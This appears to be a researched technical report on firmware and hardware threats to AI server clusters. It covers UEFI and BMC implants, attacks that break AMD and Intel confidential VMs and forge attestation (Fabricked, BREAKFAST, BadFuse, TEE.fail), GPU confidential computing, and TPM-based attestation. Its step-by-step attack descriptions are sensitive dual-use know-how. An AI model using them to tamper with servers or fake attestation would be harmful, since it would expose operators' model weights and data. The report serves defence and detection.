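Both UEFI implants reported in 2022 took more skill to build than earlier ones. LoJax and MosaicRegressor added new drivers to the firmware, which a scanner can spot as extra files. MoonBounce, which Kaspersky described in January 2022, instead changed functions inside the core component of the DXE phase. It then altered each later stage of start-up to load a malicious driver into the Windows kernel. That driver ran a small program that downloaded more malware from the internet. The whole chain ran in memory and left nothing on the disk.

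Kaspersky found the MoonBounce implant on one machine. Other computers on the same network had related malware that ran in Windows, and the attackers had been copying information from some of them. Kaspersky attributes the attack with medium to high confidence to APT41, a Chinese-speaking group, or someone close to it. Kaspersky assumes the attackers installed the implant remotely but couldn't find out how. The implant was built for an MSI system from 2014, according to Binarly (2022).

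Kaspersky's *CosmicStrand*, from July 2022, covers an implant in Gigabyte and ASUS motherboards that use the same older Intel chipset. The implant followed the start-up process into the Windows kernel in much the same way and tried to disable PatchGuard, the Windows feature that guards the kernel against changes. It then waited ten minutes before contacting its server. Kaspersky couldn't get the malware that the server sent, but on one victim's machine it found a related program that created a new administrator account.

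CosmicStrand's victims are puzzling because they were users of the free version of Kaspersky's antivirus software in China, Vietnam, Iran and Russia, and Kaspersky could not connect them to any organisation. Kaspersky attributes CosmicStrand to an unidentified Chinese-speaking group because the implant shares code with a criminal botnet and with MoonBounce.

Kaspersky doesn't know how CosmicStrand got onto the motherboards. The Chinese company Qihoo 360 reported an early version in 2017, and one victim may have bought a second-hand motherboard with the implant already installed, but Kaspersky could not confirm this. The 2017 report complicates the claim that LoJax was the first such implant found in real attacks, and Dark Reading's *Rare 'CosmicStrand' UEFI Rootkit Swings into Cybercrime Orbit* places Qihoo's discovery before LoJax.

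### Since 2022

Since then, nobody seems to have publicly reported a new implant in the motherboard firmware of a PC or server. Attackers have continued to reach the same layers, though. Some broke into BMCs through the MegaRAC flaw, but nobody has publicly reported an implant from those attacks. Moore's history of BMC attacks, which runs to 2025, lists only one implant, iLOBleed.

The clearest new case involves firewalls. In September 2025, Cisco reported that attackers had altered the start-up firmware of some of its older models, so their access survived restarts and software upgrades. The affected models lacked Secure Boot. Cisco linked the attacks to a group it already suspected of working for a state. An AI company may well have a firewall in front of its cluster of AI servers.

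### Bloomberg's disputed report

The best-known but least certain story about implants in servers comes from Bloomberg Businessweek, which reported in October 2018 that Chinese operatives had added tiny chips to Supermicro motherboards during manufacture. It said the chips had reached almost 30 companies, including Apple and Amazon, and could use the BMC to alter the operating system. Bloomberg cited 17 people but named none of those who claimed direct knowledge.

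Apple, Amazon and Supermicro denied Bloomberg's story in detail. The US Department of Homeland Security and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre said they had no reason to doubt the companies' denials. Supermicro hired an outside firm, which tested a sample of its boards and found no malicious hardware. Joe FitzPatrick, a hardware security expert whom Bloomberg had quoted by name, said the details closely matched theoretical examples he had given the reporter.

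Bloomberg stood by its reporting and published a longer article in 2021, which added claims about altered firmware in Supermicro machines. Supermicro denied the new claims too.

The attack is technically possible, since a chip wired to the BMC's flash could change the BMC's code as it loads. But eight years after Bloomberg's story, nobody has produced one of the boards for independent examination. If the chips had reached almost 30 companies, someone would probably have found one and published the evidence. Bloomberg's sources may have been describing real investigations of something narrower, but the public evidence doesn't support the story as Bloomberg told it, so operators shouldn't count it as a known attack.

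### Are such attacks rare, or rarely found?

The table covers the cases in computers and servers. It leaves out TrickBot, which only checked for weaknesses, and the Bloomberg story.

| Implant | Reported | Where it lived | Known victims | Attribution | First infection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equation Group's disk modules | 2015 | Hard-drive firmware | Very few of the group's targets | Probably the NSA | Through malware already on the machine |
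| Hacking Team's implant | 2015 | UEFI firmware | None published | Built by Hacking Team | Physical access, according to its own instructions |
| LoJax | 2018 | UEFI firmware | At least one computer | Sednit, high confidence | Probably through the group's usual backdoor |
| MosaicRegressor | 2020 | UEFI firmware | Two, both with links to North Korea | Chinese-speaking group, weak link to Winnti | Unknown |
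| iLOBleed | 2021 | Server BMC | Organisations in Iran, number unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
| MoonBounce | 2022 | UEFI firmware | One machine | APT41, medium to high confidence | Unknown, probably remote |
| CosmicStrand | 2022 | UEFI firmware | A few private individuals | Unknown Chinese-speaking group | Unknown |

LoJax, MosaicRegressor and MoonBounce were confirmed on a total of four machines. All the UEFI implants in the table target Windows, so none would take over a Linux GPU server unless modified. Only iLOBleed definitely infected servers, and it didn't depend on the operating system.

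There is good evidence that attackers use these implants sparingly. MosaicRegressor's operators put the implant on two machines out of several dozen victims, and MoonBounce's operators put theirs on only one of several machines they controlled in a network. ESET is confident that Sednit rarely used LoJax compared with its other malware. Ordinary malware is usually enough, and an attacker who installs an implant risks losing an expensive tool if someone finds it.

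The number of discoveries also depends heavily on who is looking. In 2018, ESET said it was the only major PC security software provider with a dedicated firmware scanner, and it confirmed LoJax that year. Kaspersky added a scanner in 2019 and then reported the next three UEFI implants. Both companies learn mostly about their own customers' machines. The United States banned sales of Kaspersky's software in 2024, so its scanner probably runs on few American AI servers.

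Implants have also gone unnoticed for years. Attackers were using CosmicStrand by the end of 2016, more than five years before Kaspersky's analysis. Ivan Kwiatkowski, then at Kaspersky, said this left researchers wondering what newer tools they had missed. Leaks provide more direct evidence that some implants have not been found in attacks. The NSA catalogue lists implants for the BIOS of Dell and HP servers, and leaked CIA files describe one for Apple computers, but nobody has publicly identified a victim of any of these implants.

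Firmware scanners have run on a great many ordinary PCs since 2019 and found only a few UEFI rootkits, though a good one might evade them. Packet Storm's *Discovery Of New UEFI Rootkit Exposes An Ugly Truth* reproduces an article that calls such malware exotic but not rare, which overstates how common it is on these PCs.

Much less is known about implants in servers. Scanners for motherboard firmware don't examine BMCs, GPUs, network cards or drives, and The Record reports that very few security products can detect malware in iLO. The iLOBleed attackers also drew attention to themselves by wiping disks. Someone stealing model weights would have good reason to stay hidden, and an AI company that found an implant might not announce it. The absence of AI clusters from the table is therefore only weak evidence that nobody has attacked one in this way.

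## Do enclaves and confidential virtual machines withstand hostile firmware?

An operator who can't rule out a firmware implant can try to make it useless by running workloads in a trusted execution environment (TEE). An attacker who controls both the hypervisor and the UEFI firmware should be able to crash a confidential virtual machine, but not read or change it. Researchers have broken this protection on AMD servers several times since 2025. AMD has fixed most of the flaws, but sees no need to act on one that affects its EPYC 7003 processors, codenamed Milan. Intel has a better published record, though outsiders can examine much less of its design.

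### What AMD's design relies on

SEV-SNP, AMD's technology for confidential virtual machines, encrypts their memory much as Intel's TDX does. Encryption alone wouldn't stop the hypervisor from moving encrypted pages around or putting old ones back, so SEV-SNP also has a reverse map table (RMP) that records who owns each 4-kilobyte page. The hardware checks this table before allowing an access. The security processor sets up the table and signs the attestation reports.

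The processor hardware, its microcode and the security processor's firmware remain in the trusted computing base, and a flaw in any of them can undo the protection. AMD reported in a bulletin on CVE-2024-56161 that a faulty signature check let an administrator load malicious microcode and so compromise a protected virtual machine.

The host also supplies some of the data that a virtual machine reads as it starts. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (Shen and Qin, 2026) cites BadAML, an attack that hides code in the tables that describe the hardware to the operating system. The virtual machine's kernel runs that code, and the attestation report doesn't reveal it because the start-up measurements don't cover those tables.

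### Fabricked

Fabricked, presented at the USENIX Security conference in 2026, exploits a step that AMD left to UEFI. An EPYC processor contains several chips joined by an internal network called the Infinity Fabric. The network has one set of rules for sending requests to main memory and another for sending them to devices. Schlüter and colleagues describe an attack that works roughly like this:

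1. The security processor sets the rules for main memory, which UEFI can't change, and then starts the main processor.
2. UEFI sets the rules for devices. It should then ask the security processor to lock them, but a malicious UEFI doesn't ask.
3. The hypervisor adds a rule that assigns the ownership table's addresses to a device.
4. The hypervisor turns on SEV-SNP, and the security processor writes the table's secure starting values. The network follows the false rule, so the writes never reach memory.
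5. The security processor reports success, but the table still contains whatever the hypervisor put there.

The table also protects the memory it is stored in, so an attacker who chooses its starting values can leave that memory unprotected and change any entry later.

The attack works because the network checks the device rules first when a request comes from the security processor, but not when it comes from the main processor. The researchers couldn't tell whether this was a hardware bug or intended.

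#### What the attacker gains

The researchers used the open table in two ways. The first was to turn on SEV-SNP's debug mode, in which the hypervisor can have the security processor decrypt a virtual machine's memory. They did this after attestation, because the attestation report shows whether debug mode is on and a careful customer would refuse to send data to a virtual machine that has it on.

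The debug setting is stored in an encrypted page, so the attacker can't write a chosen value to it. Changing the encrypted data scrambles the setting and has a 50% chance of turning debug mode on. The attacker can retry until it works, and the virtual machine can't detect the failed attempts. Over 1,006 runs, the attack took about two attempts and 1.6 milliseconds on average.

The second attack started an altered system image and replaced its recorded measurement with one from a genuine image. In every attempt, the security processor then signed a report that described the genuine image.

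#### Who could do it, and the fix

The attacker needs control of UEFI and the hypervisor, which a cloud provider has, but doesn't need physical access. An outsider would first have to get altered firmware onto the board, and many server makers have checks against that. Those checks don't protect a customer from a provider that controls its own boards, which is the case SEV-SNP is supposed to cover.

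Schlüter and colleagues tested only one processor, an EPYC 9135 from AMD's Zen 5 generation, on an ASRock board that accepts custom firmware. The problem appears to extend beyond Zen 5. AMD's *SEV-SNP Routing Misconfiguration* (2026) mentions "some Zen 5-based products" in its summary, but also lists fixes for the two previous generations.

AMD sent the fixes to manufacturers between 26 November and 15 December 2025, about four months before it published the bulletin. AMD also lists the lowest firmware version customers should accept in an attestation report. Google Cloud's *Security bulletins* says Google has applied the fix to its confidential virtual machines.

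AMD rates the flaw 5.9 out of 10 and counts only the damage to integrity. The score seems too low, because an attacker who turns on debug mode can also read everything in the virtual machine. Google Cloud's description includes the loss of confidentiality.

An earlier attack, RMPocalypse, also let a hypervisor control the ownership table's starting values by exploiting poor coordination between the main processor and the security processor. It affected three generations of EPYC, according to Thomas-Krenn's *Safety instructions for AMD-SB-3020*.

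### BREAKFAST

*BREAKFAST*, by Giersfeld, Schlüter and Shinde, shows that a hypervisor can do similar damage without altered UEFI firmware. The processor package contains small internal devices, including one that manages power. The hypervisor can choose the memory addresses where these devices appear, but the hardware ignores many of its writes to them because the hypervisor lacks sufficient privilege.

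The security processor has the highest privilege on the chip, and the hypervisor can instruct it to copy data. So the researchers started their own confidential virtual machine with debug mode on. They moved an internal device to addresses that overlapped the virtual machine's memory and instructed the security processor to write there. The security processor checked that the address belonged to main memory, but the hardware sent the write to the device. This is a "confused deputy" attack, in which the attacker gets a more privileged component to act for them.

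One of the devices gives access to the chip's internal control network. The researchers used this access to switch off the IOMMU's checks against the ownership table. An ordinary graphics card under the hypervisor's control could then change protected memory directly. They used the card to turn on debug mode in a victim's virtual machine and to forge its attestation. They ran each attack 100,000 times without a failure. Each run took at most a few milliseconds, except for rare cases that took up to 25 milliseconds.

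| | Fabricked | BREAKFAST |
|---|---|---|
| What the attacker controls | UEFI and the hypervisor | The hypervisor |
| What happens to the security processor's writes | They disappear | They go to an internal device the attacker chose |
| What stops working | The ownership table | The IOMMU's checks against that table |
| Tested on | Zen 5 | Zen 4 and Zen 5 |

BREAKFAST is the more worrying of the two, because an attacker who escapes from an ordinary virtual machine into the hypervisor already has the access this attack needs. AMD (2026) assigned it two vulnerability numbers and rates the more severe flaw 8.5. It warns that this flaw might let an attacker run code on the security processor, which the researchers didn't attempt.

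The BREAKFAST fixes came out in the same firmware packages as the Fabricked fixes. However, on 24 September 2026 AMD removed from its BREAKFAST bulletin the values that customers could look for in an attestation report. A report that meets the minimum for Fabricked is some evidence that the machine also has the BREAKFAST fix, but it may not be proof, because an operator can update part of the security processor's firmware separately.

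Giersfeld and colleagues also recommend deeper changes, some of which may require new hardware. The security processor could use lower privileges for routine requests and lock the internal devices' addresses before any untrusted code runs.

### How AMD ties a report to a firmware version

These fixes help a customer only if the attestation report gives the true firmware version. A dishonest operator could reinstall old, vulnerable firmware and claim to have the new version.

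The first versions of SEV signed every report with one permanent key. An attacker could install old firmware, use a flaw in it to steal the key, and then sign reports that claimed any firmware version. SEV-SNP instead uses a versioned key, the VCEK, which depends on both the chip and its firmware version.

The keys come from a chain of hashes. Versions run from 0 to 255, and each chip has a secret root seed that is the secret for version 255. To get the secret for a lower version, permanent code in the chip hashes the seed once for each step down from 255. If H is the hash function and s(n) is the secret for version n, then s(n−1) = H(s(n)). For example, the secret for version 20 is the root seed hashed 235 times.

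Suppose an attacker breaks into version 20 and steals its secret.

| Version | How its secret relates to s(20) | Can the attacker get it? |
|---|---|---|
| 21 | H(s(21)) = s(20) | No, they would have to reverse the hash |
| 20 | s(20) | They already have it |
| 19 | H(s(20)) | Yes, with one hash |
| 18 | H(H(s(20))) | Yes, with two hashes |

Once AMD releases version 21 with the flaw fixed, customers can refuse any report from version 20 or below. The attacker can't sign as version 21, so old firmware no longer helps them. AMD deliberately made it possible to work down from a newer version to older ones, so that an up-to-date machine can also produce reports for those versions.

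The real scheme is slightly more complicated because it links separate chains for the security processor's bootloader, its SEV firmware and the microcode, and adds a further hash before making the signing key.

### BadFuse

Anyone who gets the root seed can calculate the secret for every version. Shen and Qin did this on an EPYC 7413, a Milan processor, using only software.

They first needed to run their own code on the security processor, which they did with an attack they call MilanLaunchy. It exploits a flaw AMD disclosed in 2021. On Milan, AMD's signature covered the encrypted form of some firmware but not the decrypted code, so an attacker who tampered with the decryption key could change the code without invalidating the signature.

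AMD's *MilanLaunchy Firmware Loader* (2026) says the attack isn't possible on firmware released since the 2021 fix. But the faulty code is permanent, and nothing on Milan stops someone from reinstalling the older firmware. The versioned key was supposed to make this harmless by limiting the attacker to the old version's secret.

BadFuse gets around the versioned key. The root seed is stored in fuses, and the chip blocks anyone from reading them after the first moments of start-up. It doesn't block writing. Shen and Qin found two ways to exploit this:

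- They can burn the fingerprint of their own public key into the chip. The chip then accepts firmware that they have signed and labelled version 255, and gives it the secret at the top of the chain.
- They can set one bit of the seed at a time and restart the machine. If the attestation key changes, the bit was originally 0. If it doesn't, the bit was already 1. Repeating this for all 256 bits reveals the whole seed.

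AMD had designed error checks that could have interfered with the second method, but the chips leave them off.

An attacker with the seed can sign a report for any firmware version, including one AMD hasn't released. This also undermines the fix for Fabricked on Milan, where AMD tells customers to look for version 29 or higher, because the attacker can put that number in the report. They could also sign reports on a computer with no protection, as long as the customer accepts that chip's certificate.

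Shen and Qin reported BadFuse to AMD on 8 April 2026. Three weeks later, AMD replied that one of its experts saw no need for action, because the attack depends on MilanLaunchy, which uses a flaw already disclosed. That reason is weak because the customer is supposed to be protected even from a hostile operator, who can choose to install the old firmware. A customer who needs protection from the provider should probably avoid Milan.

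Newer EPYC processors check the decrypted firmware too, so MilanLaunchy doesn't work on them. It isn't known whether their fuses have the same weakness. If they do, any flaw that lets an attacker run code on the security processor could expose the seed. That may include the BREAKFAST flaw on machines without the fix. Nobody seems to have shown this.

### Intel's design

Intel's TDX has the same goal as SEV-SNP but runs mostly on the main processor. An Intel-signed software module runs there in a protected mode and manages the confidential virtual machines. Before TDX starts, other signed code and a check called MCHECK confirm that UEFI has set up the machine properly. AMD's security processor failed to make a comparable check in Fabricked.

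Schlüter and colleagues considered both Intel and AMD processors but couldn't test whether Intel's check is better, because they found its mechanism secret and undocumented. AMD, by contrast, has published much of its firmware. The difference in the number of known attacks is therefore partly due to what researchers can study.

Companies with access to Intel's code have found serious flaws in it. Google Project Zero (2023) reviewed TDX 1.0 with Intel before release and confirmed ten vulnerabilities. Security Affairs' *Google researchers found multiple security issues in Intel TDX* reports that nine required changes to the TDX code and the tenth required a change to the guide for writing compatible BIOS firmware. Schlüter and colleagues say the review found no weakness against malicious UEFI, but the tenth flaw suggests that UEFI still matters to TDX's security in some way.

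Google reviewed TDX again in 2025, spending five months on version 1.5. *Security Assessment of Intel TDX with Support for Live Migration* (Swidowski, Moghimi and colleagues, 2026) describes the review, which focused on the features added since version 1.0. SecurityWeek reports that the reviewers found five vulnerabilities and 35 lesser problems.

The worst flaw, CVE-2025-30513, was in live migration, which moves a running virtual machine to another server. The module checked the virtual machine's settings and used them a moment later. In between, a hostile host could change the virtual machine from "migratable" to "debug" and then read all its decrypted memory. CRN's *Intel* reports that this could happen after the virtual machine had passed attestation, as with the attacks on AMD's debug mode.

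Intel (2026) released updated modules on 10 February. A separate review by Microsoft and Intel also describes at least six vulnerabilities in version 1.5.

Intel's counterpart to AMD's versioned key is TCB recovery. Once a fix is released, attestation shows whether a machine has it, and Intel's *Platform Security Guidance* lists what operators need to do for each processor family. SGX, Intel's older enclave technology, uses the same process.

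Fabricked, BREAKFAST and BadFuse don't affect the Intel-based DGX B300, but they matter for GPU servers with AMD processors.

### Physical attacks

Some of the best-known attacks on TEEs require physical access to the machine. Processors encrypt what they store in main memory, but the memory modules and their wiring are outside the processor package, where a technician can reach them. Shen and Qin summarise three of these attacks.

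BadRAM changes the data a memory module provides about itself so that the module reports twice its real capacity. Two addresses then lead to the same physical memory, and an attacker can use one to bypass the protection on the other. A check during start-up can detect this.

Battering RAM defeats that check by creating the duplicate addresses only after the machine has started. The attacker does this with a cheap device placed between the processor and a DDR4 memory module.

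TEE.fail uses a probe on the wiring of DDR5, the newer type of memory. The attacker records how the encrypted data changes and works out secrets from the patterns. On Intel machines with TDX, this revealed the key used to authenticate the machine's attestation reports, so an attacker could forge them. On AMD machines, the attack bypassed a newer feature meant to hide encrypted data from the hypervisor. WireTap, a related attack, breaks SGX enclaves on servers.

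AMD excludes physical attacks from SEV-SNP's threat model but sometimes reduces the risk anyway. For example, AMD's *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* offers updates against an attack that requires physical access and could let an attacker run code on the security processor.

A physical attacker has to install equipment on each machine they want to read, but one stolen attestation key may be enough to fool customers who accept reports from any genuine machine. Memory attacks also don't always require physical access, since Shen and Qin note that attackers can sometimes carry them out through software alone.

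### What NVIDIA's GPU protection adds

NVIDIA's confidential computing mode extends a confidential virtual machine's protection to the GPU. The GPU's driver runs inside the virtual machine and establishes encryption keys with the GPU. Data passes between them through ordinary memory, which the host can read, so the sender encrypts it first.

*Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* describes a threat model where the attacker can control UEFI, System Management Mode and the BMC, and can rewrite the GPU's flash. The GPU's signature checks should stop altered firmware from running. The customer also gets a second attestation report with 64 records of the GPU's firmware and settings, and software in the virtual machine compares these records with reference values from NVIDIA.

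The customer still has to trust NVIDIA's firmware in the GPU's FSP, GSP and SEC2 controllers, along with the Microchip security chip on boards that have one.

The model's weights are unencrypted in the GPU's memory while the GPU runs the model. On the H100, that memory is inside the GPU's package, so probing it would mean opening the package, which would probably destroy the chip. Such attacks are outside the threat model. A probe like TEE.fail's is much easier to attach to the CPU's memory.

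#### Weaknesses found on the H100

To test how much of the GPU a hostile host can still see, the researchers tried to read about 4.2 million control registers. Nearly 8% returned data with protection off, but only 1,042, or about 0.02%, did with it on. NVIDIA doesn't explain what most of these registers do, so outsiders can't tell whether any of them is dangerous.

Some information also leaks from the traffic. The driver encrypts its commands to the GSP but not the data that tracks the queue. A hostile host can watch commands progress and might be able to repeat, reorder or drop some of them. The time a transfer takes can reveal something about its size. These leaks involve metadata and timing rather than prompts or weights, but the researchers couldn't fully check the path that ordinary GPU programs use because NVIDIA's software for it is closed-source. They also tested only one GPU at a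 time.

Large models need several GPUs. Asad and Grunseid describe how NVIDIA's newer B200 also encrypts NVLink, the connection between GPUs. They measured throughput losses of about 1–3% when running well-configured models and 10–13% when training on eight GPUs. Poor settings raised the loss to 30–40%, which might tempt an operator to leave the protection off.

#### What it can't protect against

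An attacker who used Fabricked or BREAKFAST to read a confidential virtual machine could probably also take the driver's keys from its memory and decrypt the traffic to the GPU. They might not need to, since the virtual machine holds the sensitive data and code before sending them to the GPU.

A confidential virtual machine also offers little protection from someone with legitimate access. In many clusters, Kubernetes administrators can open a command line inside any container they manage. Schambach, Arnautov and colleagues (2026) point out in *ENCLAVEX* that this works even when the container runs in a confidential virtual machine, which gives the administrator root access there. Their system gives decryption keys only to an application that has passed its own attestation, and disables tools for copying the application's memory. An attacker who steals an administrator's account may find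 this route much easier than any firmware attack.

### The attacks compared

Researchers demonstrated all of these attacks in laboratories or found them in code reviews. Nobody seems to have reported one in real use, but such an attack would leave few traces that a customer could see.

| Attack | Access the attacker needs | Result | Affected hardware | Fix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RMPocalypse | Hypervisor | Control of the page-ownership table | AMD EPYC, Zen 3 to Zen 5 | AMD firmware updates |
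| Fabricked | UEFI and hypervisor | Reads and changes virtual machines, forges reports | Shown on EPYC 9005, with fixes also listed for the 7003, 8004 and 9004 | Firmware from late 2025 |
| BREAKFAST | Hypervisor | Reads and changes virtual machines, forges reports | Shown on EPYC 9004 and 9005, with fixes also listed for the 7003 and 8004 | Firmware from late 2025 |
| MilanLaunchy and BadFuse | Administrator rights and a way to rewrite the SPI flash | Forges reports for any firmware version | EPYC 7003 | None for BadFuse |
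| CVE-2025-30513 | Hypervisor, during live migration | Reads the whole virtual machine | Intel processors with TDX 1.5 | TDX module from February 2026 |
| BadRAM | Usually physical access to a memory module | Reaches protected memory, forges reports | AMD processors with SEV-SNP | A check during start-up |
| Battering RAM | A device on the memory connection | Gets around the check for BadRAM | Servers with DDR4 memory | Mainly physical security |
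| TEE.fail | A probe on the memory connection | Steals Intel's attestation key, exposes patterns in AMD's encrypted memory | Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP with DDR5 memory | Mainly physical security |
| Unencrypted GPU command data | Control of the host | Tracks commands and may reorder them | NVIDIA H100 | Researchers recommend encrypting it |

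## How can an operator detect tampering below the operating system?

A confidential virtual machine's attestation report leaves out much of the server around it. To detect tampering with the motherboard firmware, the BMC or a network card, an operator needs evidence that malware there can't falsify. That evidence has to come from a component the malware doesn't control or from a record made before the malware ran.

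### Measured boot

In measured boot, each piece of start-up software hashes the next piece before running it and sends the hash to the TPM. The TPM has up to 24 platform configuration registers (PCRs), each just large enough for one hash. Software can't write a value of its choice into a register. It can only "extend" the register, which works like this:

new register value = hash(old register value ‖ component's hash)

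The symbol ‖ means that the TPM joins the two values end to end before hashing them.

Suppose a server measures three components into one register, which starts at zero. The values below are invented and shortened to four characters.

| Component | Its hash on a clean server | Register afterwards | Its hash on a server with an altered bootloader | Register afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UEFI firmware | a1f4 | 5c2e | a1f4 | 5c2e |
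| Bootloader | 77b0 | 91d8 | 3d19 | e06b |
| Kernel | c85a | 2f47 | c85a | b3f2 |

Both servers load the same kernel, but the final values differ because the registers already differed when the kernel's hash arrived.

By the time the malicious bootloader runs, the register contains e06b. Sending the TPM the genuine bootloader's hash doesn't help, because the register would then contain hash(e06b ‖ 77b0), which isn't 91d8. The malicious bootloader would need to find some x for which hash(e06b ‖ x) = 91d8. With full-length SHA-256 hashes, that would take around 2²⁵⁶ guesses, which is impossible in practice.

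A restart clears the register, but the firmware then measures the altered bootloader again. However, *TPMSpy* (Lacko and Švenda, 2026) cites attacks that reset certain TPMs without restarting the server and then fed them clean measurements. Some of these attacks used a probe on the TPM's wiring.

Real servers spread their measurements over several registers, so that replacing a network card, for example, doesn't change the value for the motherboard firmware. The usual arrangement is:

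| Register | What it covers |
|---|---|
| 0 and 1 | Motherboard firmware and its settings |
| 2 and 3 | Start-up code and settings for add-in cards |
| 4 and 5 | The bootloader and its settings |
| 7 | Secure Boot's keys and policy |
| 8 and 9 | What the bootloader measures, such as parts of the operating system |
| 10 | What the running operating system measures |

On a server that measures all its firmware, an extra driver like the one LoJax added should change register 0. A replaced GRUB like Bootkitty's should change register 4.

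The boot registers describe only the most recent start. If an attacker writes an implant to the flash chip today, the registers won't change until the server restarts, which may be weeks away if the server is running a training job.

### Remote attestation

A compromised server can't be trusted to check its own registers, so the operator uses a separate machine, called a verifier. Fedorkow, Voit and Fitzgerald-McKay (2024), in *Remote Integrity Verification of Network Devices Containing Trusted Platform Modules*, describe the procedure for routers and firewalls, and it works in much the same way for servers:

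1. The verifier sends the server a new random number.
2. The TPM combines that number with its register values and signs them, using a key that never leaves the TPM. The result is a "quote".
3. The server returns the quote and its event log, which lists every measured component with its hash.
4. The verifier checks the signature and the random number. If the server has sent an old quote, the number will be wrong.
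5. The verifier repeats the hash calculations from the log. If the results don't match the signed registers, the log is incomplete or someone has changed it.
6. The verifier compares the hashes in the log with reference values, which are the hashes of the components that should be there.

The operator needs the log to identify what changed, because a register value shows only that something did. Malware could edit the log, which the server keeps as ordinary data, but step 5 exposes any edit to entries the TPM has already received.

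Manufacturers usually supply reference values for their own firmware, but these don't cover everything because settings and hardware vary between servers. NVIDIA's *TPM Reference Measurements* provides only the register values that stay the same across machines and configurations. For the others, the operator has to record values from a server it believes is clean. If that server already has an implant, the verifier will accept the implant on every server it checks.

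Keylime, an open-source verifier for Linux machines, can raise an alert when a server fails verification, or help withhold the keys to encrypted storage until it passes. Keylime's *Attestation Security* recommends checking the bootloader's hash against a list of current versions instead of relying on Secure Boot. An operator who did this could have rejected the 11 old shims years before Microsoft revoked them.

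Lacko and Švenda built a tool that records everything a virtual machine sends to its TPM, then started machines with different versions of systemd, the program that launches services on most Linux systems, 1,000 times each. The main log was accurate, but some later measurements were in two other files. A verifier that requests only the main log can't reproduce the TPM register values that depend on those measurements, so it may reject a healthy server.

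One of the two files belongs to the Integrity Measurement Architecture (IMA), a Linux feature that measures files as programs open them. IMA extends measurement beyond start-up, but it is less reliable. *PRA-TLS* (2026) cites an experiment with Keylime and IMA in which unexpected system updates caused false alarms. The experiment also revealed five flaws that let attackers avoid detection.

### Attestation for GPUs and other devices

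Register 2 covers the start-up code that a network card gives to the main processor, but not the firmware that runs on the card itself, so the card has to provide its own report.

The common protocol for these reports is the Security Protocol and Data Model (SPDM), from DMTF, an industry group that writes standards for managing computers. DMTF's *SPDM Specification* defines messages for checking a device's identity, requesting hashes of its firmware and setting up an encrypted connection. SPDM became an international standard in February 2026, according to ISO/IEC's *Information technology — Security protocol and data model (SPDM) collection* (2026).

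The two kinds of attestation can work together. *A UEFI System with SPDM to Protect Against Unauthorized Device Connections* (2026) describes a prototype in which UEFI checks devices during start-up and records the results in the TPM. The verifier can then examine those results along with the measurements of the rest of the server.

A device also needs a signing key that malicious firmware can't misuse. Many devices use an approach called DICE (Device Identifier Composition Engine), which derives the key from the firmware:

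device's key = function(secret in the chip, hash of the firmware)

Permanent code in the chip does this calculation and then blocks access to the secret. Altered firmware has a different hash, so it gets a different key and can't sign reports as the genuine version. A legitimate update can also change the key. The Open Compute Project, which publishes open designs for data-centre hardware, notes that a certificate issued for the old key then stops working. An operator that issues its own device certificates may therefore have to replace them after an update.

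NVIDIA's H100 follows the same principle, according to *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*. The GPU combines a secret in its fuses with measurements of its firmware to create the key that signs its reports. The verifier first checks a chain of five certificates that links this key to NVIDIA. Three come from the driver, which an attacker might have altered, so the verifier replaces the top certificate with its own copy. It also checks with NVIDIA whether any certificate has been revoked. It then downloads the reference values for the GPU's driver and firmware versions and compares them with the report.

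NVIDIA creates those reference values when it builds each driver and GPU firmware version, according to its introduction to the service that distributes them. The service also has values for ConnectX-7, 8 and 9 network cards and BlueField-3 DPUs (NVIDIA's *Networking Device Attestation and CoRIM-based Reference Measurement Sharing*). Other companies' verifiers depend on NVIDIA too. Intel offers one that checks GPU reports locally but still gets the reference values from NVIDIA.

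This arrangement offers some protection against a stolen signing key. A thief could sign malicious firmware that the GPU would run, but its hash wouldn't be among NVIDIA's reference values. If an attacker changed the code inside NVIDIA before the build, however, the reference values would match the malicious version. Fedorkow and colleagues warn that insider attacks of this kind are particularly hard to spot.

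NVIDIA's reference files give the GPU measurements generic numbered names, so when a measurement doesn't match, the operator may not be able to tell which part of the GPU has changed.

### What attestation can miss

Measured boot is reliable only if the code that takes the first measurement is genuine. The TPM records whatever hash it receives and can't check whether it is correct. If an attacker replaces the first block of firmware, the new code can send the genuine block's hash, then send false hashes for everything it loads. Intel Boot Guard and AMD Platform Secure Boot should prevent this, but many manufacturers have left AMD's feature off. In Keylime's example server, the BMC allows only genuine UEFI firmware to load, so an attacker who controlled that BMC could also make the TPM's records unreliable.

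The log and registers also can't reveal tampering with an unmeasured component, because both omit it and so still match. Lacko and Švenda's tool can't find such gaps either, because it has access only to what the machine sends to the TPM.

Other attacks start after the server has taken accurate boot measurements. The EDK II network-boot flaw lets an attacker change firmware in memory after the server has recorded the correct hash. If an attacker uses a stolen administrator account to load a kernel rootkit a week after start-up, the boot registers don't change.

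Operators can catch more of these attacks by recording what the firmware does. *Peacock* (Cochavi Gorelik, Fadlon and colleagues, 2026) adds a module to UEFI that logs the services other firmware programs use, such as loading a program or writing a file. The TPM protects the log, and a remote server checks it for suspicious behaviour. Peacock detected four real bootkits and implants, Glupteba, BlackLotus, LoJax and MosaicRegressor. The module has to be part of the firmware and load before any malicious driver, so it doesn't help if the attacker can replace it. Most operators would also need their server maker to add it.

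An old firmware release with a known flaw can pass every attestation check, because it is still genuine and the manufacturer once published its hash. The operator therefore has to remove old releases from the verifier's list of accepted versions as fixes come out.

A correct report can come from the wrong machine. A compromised server could pass the verifier's random number to a clean server and return the clean server's quote as its own, with a fresh number and a valid signature. To prevent this, the verifier needs a record of which TPM belongs to which server. Fedorkow and colleagues recommend certificates that tie the signing key to the device's serial number. Keylime doesn't check a server's identity by default, so the operator has to set up such a link. Someone who moves a TPM chip into a different machine may still get past this check.

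A customer who rents an ordinary virtual machine has weaker evidence, because its TPM is usually software run by the provider. An attacker who controls the provider's hypervisor can make that TPM report anything. Confidential virtual machines are meant to prevent this, but researchers have forged reports from those machines too.

### Reading the firmware directly

An operator can also copy the contents of the flash chip and compare them with the manufacturer's image. This can reveal an implant before the next restart, and it doesn't rely on the firmware to measure itself. The two never match exactly, because each server stores its own settings and serial numbers. The operator should compare the code byte by byte and check the settings separately, because data can be harmful without being code, as in LogoFAIL-style attacks.

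The reliability of the firmware copy depends on how the operator made it. The easiest way is to read the chip from the running operating system. ESET's scanner found LoJax this way, so the method works against implants that don't interfere with the read. But a kernel rootkit can return a clean copy in place of the chip's real contents, and malware in SMM may be able to do the same.

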